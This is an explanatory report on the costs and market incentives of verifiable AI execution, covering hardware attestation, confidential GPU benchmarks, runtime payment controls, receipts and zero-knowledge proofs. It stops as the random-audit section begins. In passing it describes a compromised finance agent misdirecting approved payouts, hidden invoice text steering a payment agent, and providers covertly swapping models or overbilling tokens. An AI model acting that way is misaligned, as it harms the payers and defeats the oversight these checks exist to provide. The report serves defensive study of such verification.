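# Who pays for verifiable AI execution, and whether markets will adopt it

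## What verifiable execution is and who could pay for it

Verifiable execution means running software so that an outsider can check what ran and which rules the system enforced, without having to trust the operator. The idea is older than modern AI, but it has become more pressing as businesses hand work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by calling other software.

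A bookkeeping firm might use an AI agent to pay a client company's suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends instructions to a bank. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is the business that uses the agent, here the bookkeeping firm. A relying party is anyone who acts on evidence about the agent, such as the client, the bank, an auditor, an insurer or a court. Better evidence exists, but somebody has to pay for it, and today a relying party mostly gets a log. Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that the log comes from the same side whose conduct is in question.

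### What the evidence shows about a payment

An attestation is a signed, hardware-backed statement of which code a machine has loaded. It usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Running a workload inside a TEE is called confidential computing, and some of the GPUs that run AI models now support it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. As the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. When the program produces an output, the platform signs an attestation containing that hash and a second hash covering the input and output. The checker confirms that the signature traces back to the chip maker or cloud company, that the first hash matches the published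 code, and that the second matches the messages exchanged. The bank would then know that the payment instruction came from the approved program.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties in this exchange. It was published as RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The machine running the agent is the Attester, and it produces Evidence. The chip maker is an Endorser, which vouches that the machine can produce honest Evidence. Whoever publishes the correct fingerprints is a Reference Value Provider. A Verifier compares the Evidence with the fingerprints and issues an Attestation Result. The bank, as Relying Party, decides whether to act on that result. In the "passport" arrangement, the agent's machine collects the result and can show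 it to several banks. In the "background check" arrangement, the bank receives the Evidence and forwards it to a Verifier. This vocabulary fits agents better than the file formats do, since, as Messous (2026) points out, the Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for such statements, defines no claims specific to AI.

Knowing which code ran can be of little use if the code is poor. Jin and colleagues attested a guardrail, a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, but the filter caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) adds that a trusted execution environment (TEE) running exactly the right code can still carry out a series of actions that nobody authorised.

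Runtime enforcement addresses that gap. It checks each of an agent's actions against a policy before the action takes effect, and blocks those that fail. In a design from Rhodes and Kang's *Provable Authority* (2026), the agent proposes payments but has no unrestricted access to the bank account. The system approves a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor using the rules alone. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor has to wait until the system has verified the payee and the destination account, and two authorised people have approved the identical instruction. These checks establish that a payment followed the rules, as long as no payment can bypass them. The design therefore gives only one component the credentials to make changes. If another component can also move money, the design's cryptographic guarantees no longer cover what happens.

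The bank and the client may want proof of the check afterwards. An execution receipt is a tamper-evident record that a given action passed a given check. Figuera's version contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. A dishonest operator could sign a false record, so Figuera has the receiving service, in this case the bank, sign the receipt, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. If the operator signs instead, an attestation can tie the record to a machine in a known state, but Sokolov (2026) notes in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* that the record is still a self-report. In Sokolov's payment example, the relying party still has to check separately that the mandate is valid, that it covers the supplier and amount, and that nobody has used the same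 authorisation before.

A zero-knowledge proof is a short mathematical proof that a computation ran as stated, and it keeps the computation's private inputs hidden. With one, the provider could show that a particular model, given a particular invoice, returned "pay", without revealing the model's weights or the client's prices, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker. But the proof covers only the computation. The invoice may be forged, and the proof does not by itself show that anyone authorised the payment or that the money moved. Such proofs also take a great deal of computing for large models. A related method, the random audit, takes less because it verifies only a small random share of requests. It can catch a provider that swaps in a cheaper model thousands of times a day, but would probably miss a single diverted payment.

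None of this evidence shows that the payment was wise. The goods may never have arrived, or text hidden in an invoice may have steered the model towards a dishonest supplier on the approved list. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of payments that have valid paperwork but don't do what the payer wants. A finance agent has four payouts to make, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves the original recipients in advance, along with one alternative for each payout and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The business then decides to redirect the payout of 12. Before the payment service can verify that decision, a compromised agent sends the 12 units to the original recipient and redirects one of the payouts of 4 instead. Sixteen of the 24 units go to the wrong place, even though every transfer has a valid signature, an approved amount and an approved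 recipient. The paper proves that no control using the same information can reduce that worst case without also blocking a plan the payer had approved.

### The possible payers and the kinds of cost

At least seven parties could carry some of the expense.

| Possible payer | What it would spend money on | Why it might |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Isolation hardware, signing keys, certificates | Sells more chips, or dearer ones |
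| Cloud company | Suitable machines, a verification service | Wins customers with sensitive data |
| Provider | Running the model in a TEE, proofs, audits | Can back up its claims about the model |
| Deployer | Policies, integration, human review | Suffers fewer losses, has a defence in a dispute |
| Customer | A higher price, its own checking | Avoids losses it would otherwise bear |
| Insurer | Inspections, premium discounts | Pays fewer claims |
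| State | Subsidies, public verification services | Limits harm to third parties |

The deployer has the largest share of the work that nobody else can do. *CAVA* (2026) notes that providers can report on what their models do, but deployers own the production systems, the customer data and the business authority. A provider cannot know, for example, that a particular client wants two signatures for amounts above $25,000.

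Verification adds overhead, which is the extra time, computing or money needed to do the same work. Hardware and latency are the easiest parts for engineers to measure. TEEs may need larger machines, and Jin and colleagues found that theirs slowed responses by about a third. That delay would annoy someone chatting with a bot but hardly matters for an invoice due on Friday. Engineering is harder to price because someone must write the payment policy, connect it to the accounts and keep it current as suppliers change.

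Controls can also block legitimate work, since a rule strict enough to stop a fraud will sometimes hold up a genuine supplier. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) quantifies this trade-off for software that wraps an agent in controls. On high-risk tasks, one fixed set of controls lowered the success rate, so the break-even point rose with the value of a success. The controls broke even once a wrongly approved result cost $0.27 if a success was worth $1, or $1.84 if a success was worth $20. These thresholds look low partly because they count only the cost of running the model. They leave out integration, maintenance, human review and the value of correct results that the controls withheld.

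Disclosure is another drawback of verifiable execution. Jin and colleagues require the guardrail to be open source so that outsiders can recognise its fingerprint, but this also lets an attacker study it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that Evidence can contain personal or system information, which the relying party may see in the background-check arrangement.

### Why the party that pays may not be the party that gains

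An externality is a cost that a decision places on people who had no part in it. If a bookkeeping firm's AI agent misdirects a transfer, the supplier who goes unpaid had no say in which agent the firm chose. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but hardly $1 to stop strangers using it to attack Amazon. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. In its model, the cost of automating work falls much faster than the cost of having people verify it, until firms find it profitable to deploy unverified agents and leave much of the risk to everyone else. The model is theoretical and does not measure what firms actually do.

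Liability can change the incentive. Anderson recounts that when customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove them wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands customers had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. The American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave the general principle. As Pardolesi and Tassone summarise it in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, the law should put liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party able to prevent the harm at least expense, to minimise the combined cost of accidents, avoiding them, spreading the risk and running the system. For a payment beyond an agreed limit, that party is probably the bookkeeping firm, which can set the limit. For a flaw in the TEE, it is the chip maker. A liability shift, which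 moves a loss to the party that did not adopt a given safeguard, is one way to apply this principle.

Customers could also pay more for safer agents, if they can tell which ones are safer. The economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't judge quality, sellers of good products can leave the market. Anderson illustrates this "market for lemons" with used cars. Half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000 and only bad cars are for sale. Similarly, any bookkeeping firm can advertise its agent as "secure", whether or not it is. Benchmarks may not help buyers tell the difference either. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market in which some low-quality systems match the good ones on measured accuracy.

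Verification could supply the missing information, but it matters who buys it. Anderson complains that under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays the evaluator and so shops around for a lenient one. An agent's operator would have the same incentive if it chose its own Verifier.

Network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, slow early adoption. Anderson notes that credit cards took almost two decades to take off for this reason. Similarly, receipts signed by one bank are of little use to a firm that pays through twelve banks. Figuera concedes that his own protocol has this problem, because services would have to issue the receipts and currently have no reason to.

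Finally, the party that receives the bill may pass it on. Economists study this in taxation, and *The Equity Implications of Taxation* (Embaye, 2026) distinguishes the party that sends the money to the government from the party that ends up poorer. The side of the market less able to respond to price bears more of the burden. Elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small added cost is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. To use invented numbers, if bookkeeping firms have a supply elasticity of 3 and their clients have a demand elasticity of 1, the clients bear three quarters of the cost of verification, even if the cloud company invoices only the firms.

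### When a deployer will adopt

These considerations fit into one inequality. A deployer that looks only to its own profit adopts verification if

c ≤ s·Δp·L + m + g

Here c is the cost of verification per task, including blocked work. L is the loss if the task goes wrong, and Δp is the amount by which verification lowers the probability of that loss. The deployer's share of the loss is s, m is the price premium customers pay for a verified task, and g is the penalty per task that the deployer expects to avoid by verifying. Society gains whenever c is below Δp·L. The other terms drop out because s only determines who bears the loss, and m and g only move money between parties.

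Some invented figures show how the two tests can give different results. Suppose a misdirected payment costs $10,000, and verification costs 2 cents per payment and prevents one misdirected payment in every 100,000. The expected saving is 10 cents per payment, so society gains 8 cents after paying for the check. But if the bookkeeping firm's contract leaves nine tenths of any loss with the client, the firm would save only 1 cent for every 2 cents it spent, so it declines. Over a million payments, it avoids spending $20,000 and allows $100,000 of preventable losses, of which it bears $10,000. If the client ran the agent itself and bore the whole loss, it would buy the verification without any outside pressure.

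The firm is only 1 cent per payment short of adopting verification, and several changes could close that gap. A contract or a law could raise the firm's share of losses from a tenth to a fifth. A regulator could fine unverified operators $10,000 a year, which is 1 cent on each of a million payments. Engineers could halve the cost of verification. Or the client, which would save 9 cents, could pay 1 cent more. It would do so only if it could tell real verification from a false claim of it, and the lemons problem makes that doubtful.

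Δp differs between the techniques. Runtime enforcement affects it directly by stopping bad payments. A receipt does not block payments, so it works mainly by making people more careful and by helping a court or insurer decide who should bear the loss, which may raise s.

L varies even more. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot price an agent from its model alone, because the same model produces different losses for different customers, tasks and assets. *The Headless Firm* (2026) puts the expected liability from actions such as financial settlement orders of magnitude above the cost of computing. But verification is worth buying only if it reduces expected liability by more than c, and computing is only part of c. If the payments are small and a mistake costs $50, the same check saves a twentieth of a cent, so a rule forcing deployers to spend 2 cents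 on it would waste money.

The deployer's size also matters, because much of the engineering cost is fixed. If integration cost $10,000 a year, for example, it would add 1 cent per payment for a deployer making a million payments a year and $1 per payment for one making ten thousand. The smaller deployer would not pay that to save 10 cents per payment, even if it bore every loss itself, unless a cloud company or provider built the system once and spread the cost over many customers.

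## Confidential computing on GPUs: what hardware attestation costs

Confidential computing is the easiest kind of verification for a cloud company to build once and rent to many customers. The bookkeeping firm, or the provider behind its agent, would rent a GPU in confidential mode, load the model, and show the bank an attestation before the agent sends its first payment. NVIDIA has offered this mode since its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and extended it in the next generation, Blackwell (the B200 and B300). Applications run in this mode without changes, but usually more slowly. Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third, and much of that variation comes from differences in software and workload.

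### What the hardware encrypts

A confidential GPU depends on a confidential CPU. The model's software runs in a virtual machine that Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates from the rest of the computer. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator never sees, and decrypts the data only inside the chip.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret at start-up and derive from it the keys for everything they later exchange. The GPU then signs a report on its state with a key that traces back to one burned into the chip at the factory. A Verifier compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values, and the owner releases secrets such as the model's decryption key only if they match. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for attestation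 of the CPU and GPU together, on a test machine that skipped a few of the checks. Attestation usually happens once, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of a payment.

The lasting overhead comes from keeping the operator out afterwards. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so software on the CPU encrypts a copy of the data and puts it in a staging area in ordinary memory. The GPU then fetches the copy and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The CPU also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU. When a model needs several GPUs, Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. The H100 leaves NVLink unprotected, so confidential H100s have to exchange data through the host computer, which is much slower, as Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Confidential LLM Inference*.

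According to Yin and Wang (2026) in *The Serialized Bridge*, access controls protect the GPU's memory, but the data in it is not encrypted. Arithmetic therefore slows down very little. On a B300, Yin and Wang ran large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a language model's work, at 99.8% of normal speed. Transfers from the CPU to the GPU, however, fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second.

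A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the CPU and GPU exchange commands and results at every step, so small delays in these transfers add up. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time to send one command from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One popular serving program sent about 185 commands per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once as a CUDA graph, which the GPU replays as a unit. In a synthetic test, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode when the CPU sent every command separately, and 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed a recording.

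Serving software also saves time by copying out the results of one step while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the work queued behind it, so the GPU sits idle. Yin and Wang found that on a B300, this overlap saved about 3 milliseconds per step in normal mode but added about 4 in confidential mode. Turning off the overlap with a single setting closed 57% of the gap between the two modes.

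### Two benchmarks from 2026

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests by Mozilla's Anonym team on one H100 rented from Google Cloud. The team sent ten requests a second to Mistral-7B, a small model, and five a second to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. In confidential mode, the average wait for the first token rose by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. Throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, differed between modes by 17.7% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen.

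Wang and colleagues calculate those throughput gaps by dividing the difference between the two modes by the confidential-mode figure. Mistral, for example, produced 1,459 tokens a second in normal mode and 1,239 in confidential mode. Dividing by the normal-mode figure instead gives the share of output lost, which is about 15% for Mistral and 17% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues' percentages equal the rise in cost per token when the hourly rent stays the same.

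The waiting times are a poor guide to ordinary use. Wang and colleagues label them in seconds, which would mean that Mistral took 280 seconds to begin an answer even in normal mode. In a separate test with up to 100 requests in progress, the same type of machine completed about 1.5 requests a second. The ten requests a second in the waiting-time test would have overloaded it in either mode, so most of the wait was probably queueing. In the separate test, Qwen reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, at 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress, compared with 1.01 with 40 in normal mode. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point. They turned off Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, for the tests and do not claim that the configuration was fully secure.

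Asad and Grunseid ran tests on a server with eight B200s, using the same disks, models and GPUs and changing only whether the confidential features were on. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing as a service and gains if buyers think the slowdown is small. With tuned software, MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With stock software, a small model on a single GPU lost 34 to 39%. A patch that moves the blocked copy so it no longer holds up other work brought the single-GPU loss below 1%. The throughput tests before and after the patch used different models, but a timing test also showed that the patch restored normal speed.

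Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange far more data. Asad and Grunseid report a performance penalty of 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. But one of their runs, which used a more compact 8-bit number format, took 24% longer in confidential mode, so the 10 to 13% range holds only for some configurations.

### Why the figures differ so much

Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, also tested H100s rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives NVIDIA's own figures for the B300. Yin and Wang of Phala, another company that builds confidential-computing software, tested the B300 too. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35 to 63% on an H200. Their time between tokens rose by 35 to 74%, which suggests that they, like Wang and colleagues, divided the drop in throughput by the confidential figure. The loss of throughput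 would then be about 26 to 39%.

| Study | Hardware | Model and conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Google Cloud | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, heavy load | 15% and 17% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Azure | Llama2-7B, various loads and prompt lengths | 4–8% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, short prompts and answers | About 26–39% |
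| Asad and Grunseid, stock software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 1.5–3.6% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Five models, before their fixes | 1–28% |

Newer hardware does not necessarily reduce the performance loss from confidential computing. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and about 26% on a B300 running the same model. The B300 does the arithmetic faster, but transfers over the encrypted link take about as long on both chips, so they make up a larger share of each step on the B300.

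Software probably accounts for most of the difference between NVIDIA's results and the worst of Yin and Wang's, since both used B300s. NVIDIA ran software with the copy patch, recorded commands and a fix for the tool that chooses the fastest routines. Stock software had only part of the benefit of these changes, or none.

The overhead also depends on the workload. Yin and Wang's lowest figure, 1%, comes from a server that received only about 1.2 requests a second and so had spare capacity. A bookkeeping firm whose GPU is idle for much of the day might likewise lose no useful output. Chrapek and colleagues found that large batches and long prompts also reduce the overhead on a single GPU, because they give the GPU more arithmetic to do for each exchange with the CPU.

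When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential computing reduces throughput more for short answers than for long ones. Asad and Grunseid found that MiniMax lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long and 1.1% when they were 2,048. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. An agent that reads a long invoice and returns a short payment instruction fits the pattern with the larger loss. How engineers divide the model between GPUs can change the effect of prompt length. In one layout that splits the attention calculations between GPUs, the loss rose from 9% to 14.5% as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model and no such split, it fell from 11% to 2%.

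None of this fully explains why two groups, each running a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, measured performance losses of 15% and 4 to 8%. They used different clouds, CPUs and models, and Wang and colleagues did not record the low-level timings needed to locate the delay. For planning, it seems reasonable to expect a single-digit percentage loss from a provider that has tuned its software, and 15 to 40% from an untuned system.

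### From overhead to cost per token

Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour in either mode and is always busy. At the normal-mode speed Wang and colleagues report, Mistral generates 5.25 million tokens an hour, at $0.57 per million. In confidential mode it generates 4.46 million, at $0.67 per million. If the bookkeeping agent generated 10,000 tokens for each invoice, confidential mode would add about a tenth of a cent per invoice.

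Cloud companies may also charge more for the machine itself. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a surcharge of $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small fees for processors and memory. The total is about $1.10 an hour for the type of machine that Wang and colleagues rented. CloudPrice, a price tracker, lists that machine's ordinary price on its page *a3-highgpu-1g* as starting at $8,015 a month, or about $10.98 an hour, so the surcharge is around 10%. With the higher rent and fewer tokens per hour combined, the cost on Mistral would rise 29%, from $2.09 to $2.71 per million tokens.

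Azure's list prices include no such surcharge where the two versions can be compared directly. In the region East US 2, CloudPrice lists both the confidential H100 machine (*Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5*) and the ordinary one (*Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5*) at $6.98 an hour. Chrapek and colleagues tested these machine series, so at equal prices the 4 to 8% loss they measured would raise the cost per token by about 5 to 8%. Microsoft had already cut prices for confidential CPU machines by up to a third in 2022, to remove their per-core premium over general-purpose machines (*Announcing price reductions for Azure confidential computing*).

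The confidential machine is harder to get than the ordinary one, even at the same list price. CloudPrice lists the ordinary Azure machine in 28 regions and the confidential one in four. Customers outside those four regions may have to send their data further or move to a more expensive region. Microsoft lists only one size of confidential H100 machine, which has one GPU. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* also names only one machine type, available in three zones. A model too large for one H100 would need different hardware.

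Even at Google's prices, the extra cost for a 10,000-token invoice is about 0.6 cents, less than the 1 cent per payment that the bookkeeping firm stood to save in the earlier example, where it bore only a tenth of any loss. But that saving assumed a check that prevented misdirected payments. Attestation alone does not prevent them, so the firm would still have to pay for the check.

That check may not need a GPU, because a program that compares a payment with a list of rules can run in a confidential virtual machine on an ordinary CPU. In Intel's tests, which Microsoft published in 2026, these machines kept 97 to 99% of normal performance on standard processor benchmarks and 97% on a web server, but only 86% on a database. Prowess Consulting, which Microsoft commissioned, found 92 to 98% on AMD machines. A payment system that reads and writes many records may therefore lose more performance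 than one that only evaluates rules.

CPUs can also run small language models. Chrapek and colleagues found that CPU TEEs reduced throughput by less than 10% on a single processor. On machines with two processors, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24% for Intel's TDX and to as much as 230% for SGX, an older Intel design. At rental prices, a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU when it handled few requests at once. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, or when prompts grew longer. Intel supplied hardware for this work, and the model tested, Llama2-7B, is small by current standards, but a firm with a few hundred invoices a day might well find a CPU sufficient.

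### Engineering work that benchmarks leave out

Tuning can remove most of the slowdown, but it takes specialist work. At $3 an hour, a GPU that runs all year costs about $26,000. If confidential mode cuts its throughput by 35%, replacing the lost output costs about $14,000 a year. If tuning reduces the loss to 3%, that cost falls to about $800. The saving of about $13,000 would not pay a specialist's salary for a firm with one GPU, but a provider with a hundred would save $1.3 million a year. The work makes more sense for large providers and cloud companies, or for NVIDIA, which sells more chips if confidential mode runs well. NVIDIA says it is working with the developers of open serving software to improve performance in confidential mode. Once the standard versions include the fixes, smaller users get them without hiring anyone.

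Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model has slowed down. Asad and Grunseid point out that NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions, because precise timings could leak protected data. Engineers can still measure the whole system and trace the CPU side. Some software uses the disabled timing functions to choose its fastest routines, and selects slower ones without them.

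Confidential computing can also slow start-up. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters into a confidential B300 using the default method. With that delay, a provider that adds machines when demand rises would have to keep spare ones running or make customers wait. Yin and Wang cut the loading time to 8.4 seconds by preparing several encrypted channels in advance, but this again requires specialist software that a small deployer would be unlikely to write.

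Large services often read prompts on some servers and write answers on others, and rely on GPUs sending data directly over the network. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this direct route, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. They did not measure the effect on performance. Cloud and chip companies are developing a standard called TDISP, which would let a confidential virtual machine exchange data securely with a GPU or network card without the staging area. Microsoft demonstrated it on Azure for networking in 2026, but the GPU systems in these benchmarks did not use it.

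### How far the hardware can be trusted

A bank that accepts an attestation replaces its trust in the bookkeeping firm with trust in a few chip makers. NVIDIA supplies the GPU's signing key, the reference values, and the service a Verifier uses to check whether a certificate is still valid. The CPU's part of the attestation depends on Intel or AMD in the same way. If one of these companies made a mistake or raised its prices, the bank and the firm would have few alternatives. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this dependence.

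Outsiders also have difficulty checking the design. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works from patents, open parts of the driver and intercepted messages, because much of the rest is closed. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. They also list published flaws in both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and note that an attacker who breaks into the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, so for as long as a relying party such as the bank accepts attestations, it has to check which version a machine is running and refuse old ones.

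Attestation also leaves a gap on machines with several GPUs. On the B300 server that Yin and Wang tested, the operator's own software divides the GPUs among customers and sets the routes between them. A customer can attest its virtual machine and its GPUs, but not that software or those routes, so it has to trust the operator for both.

Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated hardware of this kind, so an attestation offers less protection against someone who can open the server than against someone who can only log in to it. The machine's location therefore matters to the bank. If the bookkeeping firm rents from a large cloud company, forging an attestation would probably require help from an employee of a business with little to gain from one diverted payment. If the firm keeps the server in its own office, the firm has the best opportunity to tamper with the attestation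 that is supposed to verify its own conduct.

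## Mathematical proofs and random audits of model outputs

The bookkeeping firm may not get the model it pays for. A provider that charges for a large model can answer some requests with a smaller one, or with a quantised copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and runs faster. It can also bill for more tokens than the model produced. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens without seeing them. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, point out that a false count leaves no trace in the answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that routing services, which pass requests on to providers, could also secretly swap in a cheaper model.

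Some researchers try to identify a model from its answers alone, but Guo and colleagues object that such tests take many queries and that a provider can evade them by swapping models at random. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid these problems. Unlike attestation, they also don't require trusting a chip maker, but they cost much more.

### How a proof works

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks. The first is a commitment, in which the provider publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights. The provider cannot then change the weights without detection, but can still prove facts about them while keeping them secret.

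The second, sumcheck, deals with matrix multiplication, where each entry in the result is a long sum. Suppose the provider claims that about a million terms add up to v. The provider splits the terms in half and sends a short polynomial whose value at 0 is the total of the first half and at 1 the total of the second. The customer checks that these two values add up to v, then picks a random number r. The polynomial's value at r is the total of a new list, half as long, that blends the two halves in proportions set by r. The provider must then prove that total the same way. After 20 rounds only one term remains, and the customer checks it against the commitment.

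A false total forces the provider to send a false polynomial. For a matrix product, the polynomials have degree two, so the false one agrees with the true one for at most two values of r. Many systems choose r from about 2²⁵⁶ numbers, so the next total is almost certain to be false too. The error carries through to the last term, where a check against the commitment reveals it. Software usually derives r from a hash, so the provider can produce the proof alone and attach it to the answer.

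Some steps in a language model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as sums. For these, the provider uses a lookup. It commits in advance to a table of all valid input-output pairs, then proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### Why proving takes longer than computing

GPUs are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, which can be 256 bits long. Until recently, provers did not use the parts of the GPU that make AI fast. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value, not only the answer. Xia and colleagues cite a system that proves one step of fine-tuning, which adapts a model to new data. For a 7-billion-parameter model with about 14 gigabytes of weights, the proof used 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, one layer at a time. The prover must also hash or encode much of this data, and move it around when it does not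 fit in the GPU's memory.

In a test of zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as the ordinary computation, with the lower ratio for the longer prompt. Doubling the prompt from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised proving time by only 42%, so short requests take more proving time per token.

Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, so the bank could do it for almost nothing. The provider would bear nearly all the cost of producing the proof and would have to recover that cost through its prices.

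### What proofs cost now

zkLLM reports that proving a single 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds. DeepProve, a newer system, proves whole generated answers but has so far worked only on small models. Xia and colleagues could not get it to run a model with 7 billion parameters.

In August 2026 the Israeli start-up Attestable reported much faster results for Gemma 4 31B, a model of useful size. It reached 53 tokens per second on one sequence of 16,000 tokens, and 77 on four sequences of 4,000. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, Attestable's post labels these "alpha results" and omits the total proving time, the memory needed, the name of the proof system and any analysis of its security. In August outsiders could not repeat the tests. The prover handles 16,000 tokens of context, a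 sixteenth of what Gemma allows, and converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The proof therefore covers a quantised version of the model, which matters to a buyer who is worried about quantisation.

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and published its code. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a speed of 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times.

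| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53–77 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 110 |

These systems differ in hardware, security level and number format, so the table shows only the rough scale of progress. Better chips explain some of the progress, but tuning old software probably explains little, since Xia and colleagues made four engineering changes to zkLLM and cut its proving time only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

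Ordinary servers handle many requests at once, so their total output is much higher than the speed of a single conversation. If FlashProve's speed and overhead come from the same test, an H100 running Maverick would normally process between 7,700 and 10,450 tokens per second. Gemma 4 31B uses nearly twice as many parameters per token, so it might reach 4,200 to 5,700 tokens per second, or 55 to 110 times Attestable's rates. Many servers are much slower. The H100 in Mozilla's tests produced 1,459 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, which scales to about 330 for Gemma. Attestable's prover would be only four to six times slower than that server.

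At $3 an hour for the GPU, proving the 10,000 tokens that the bookkeeping agent generates for an invoice would cost about 8 cents with FlashProve, 11 to 16 cents with Attestable, and more than $3 with zkLLM. Confidential computing added 0.1 to 0.6 cents. Eight cents is trivial for a $50,000 payment, but the proof would not catch a forged invoice. For routine invoices, the proof costs more than it could save the firm.

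For now, parties that hope to benefit later are funding this work. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that Attestable raised $20 million from investors led by TLV Partners and Altimeter Capital. Anthropic, itself a provider, could use proofs to back up claims about its own models.

A customer that already uses cryptography to hide its prompts from the provider may be able to add verification with little extra computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes checks that require computing only a few extra tokens, but hiding the prompts itself adds a large overhead.

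### Checking a random sample

Random audits need far fewer proofs than proving every output, because a provider has to cheat often to save much money. IMMACULATE, a system built by Guo and colleagues, works this way.

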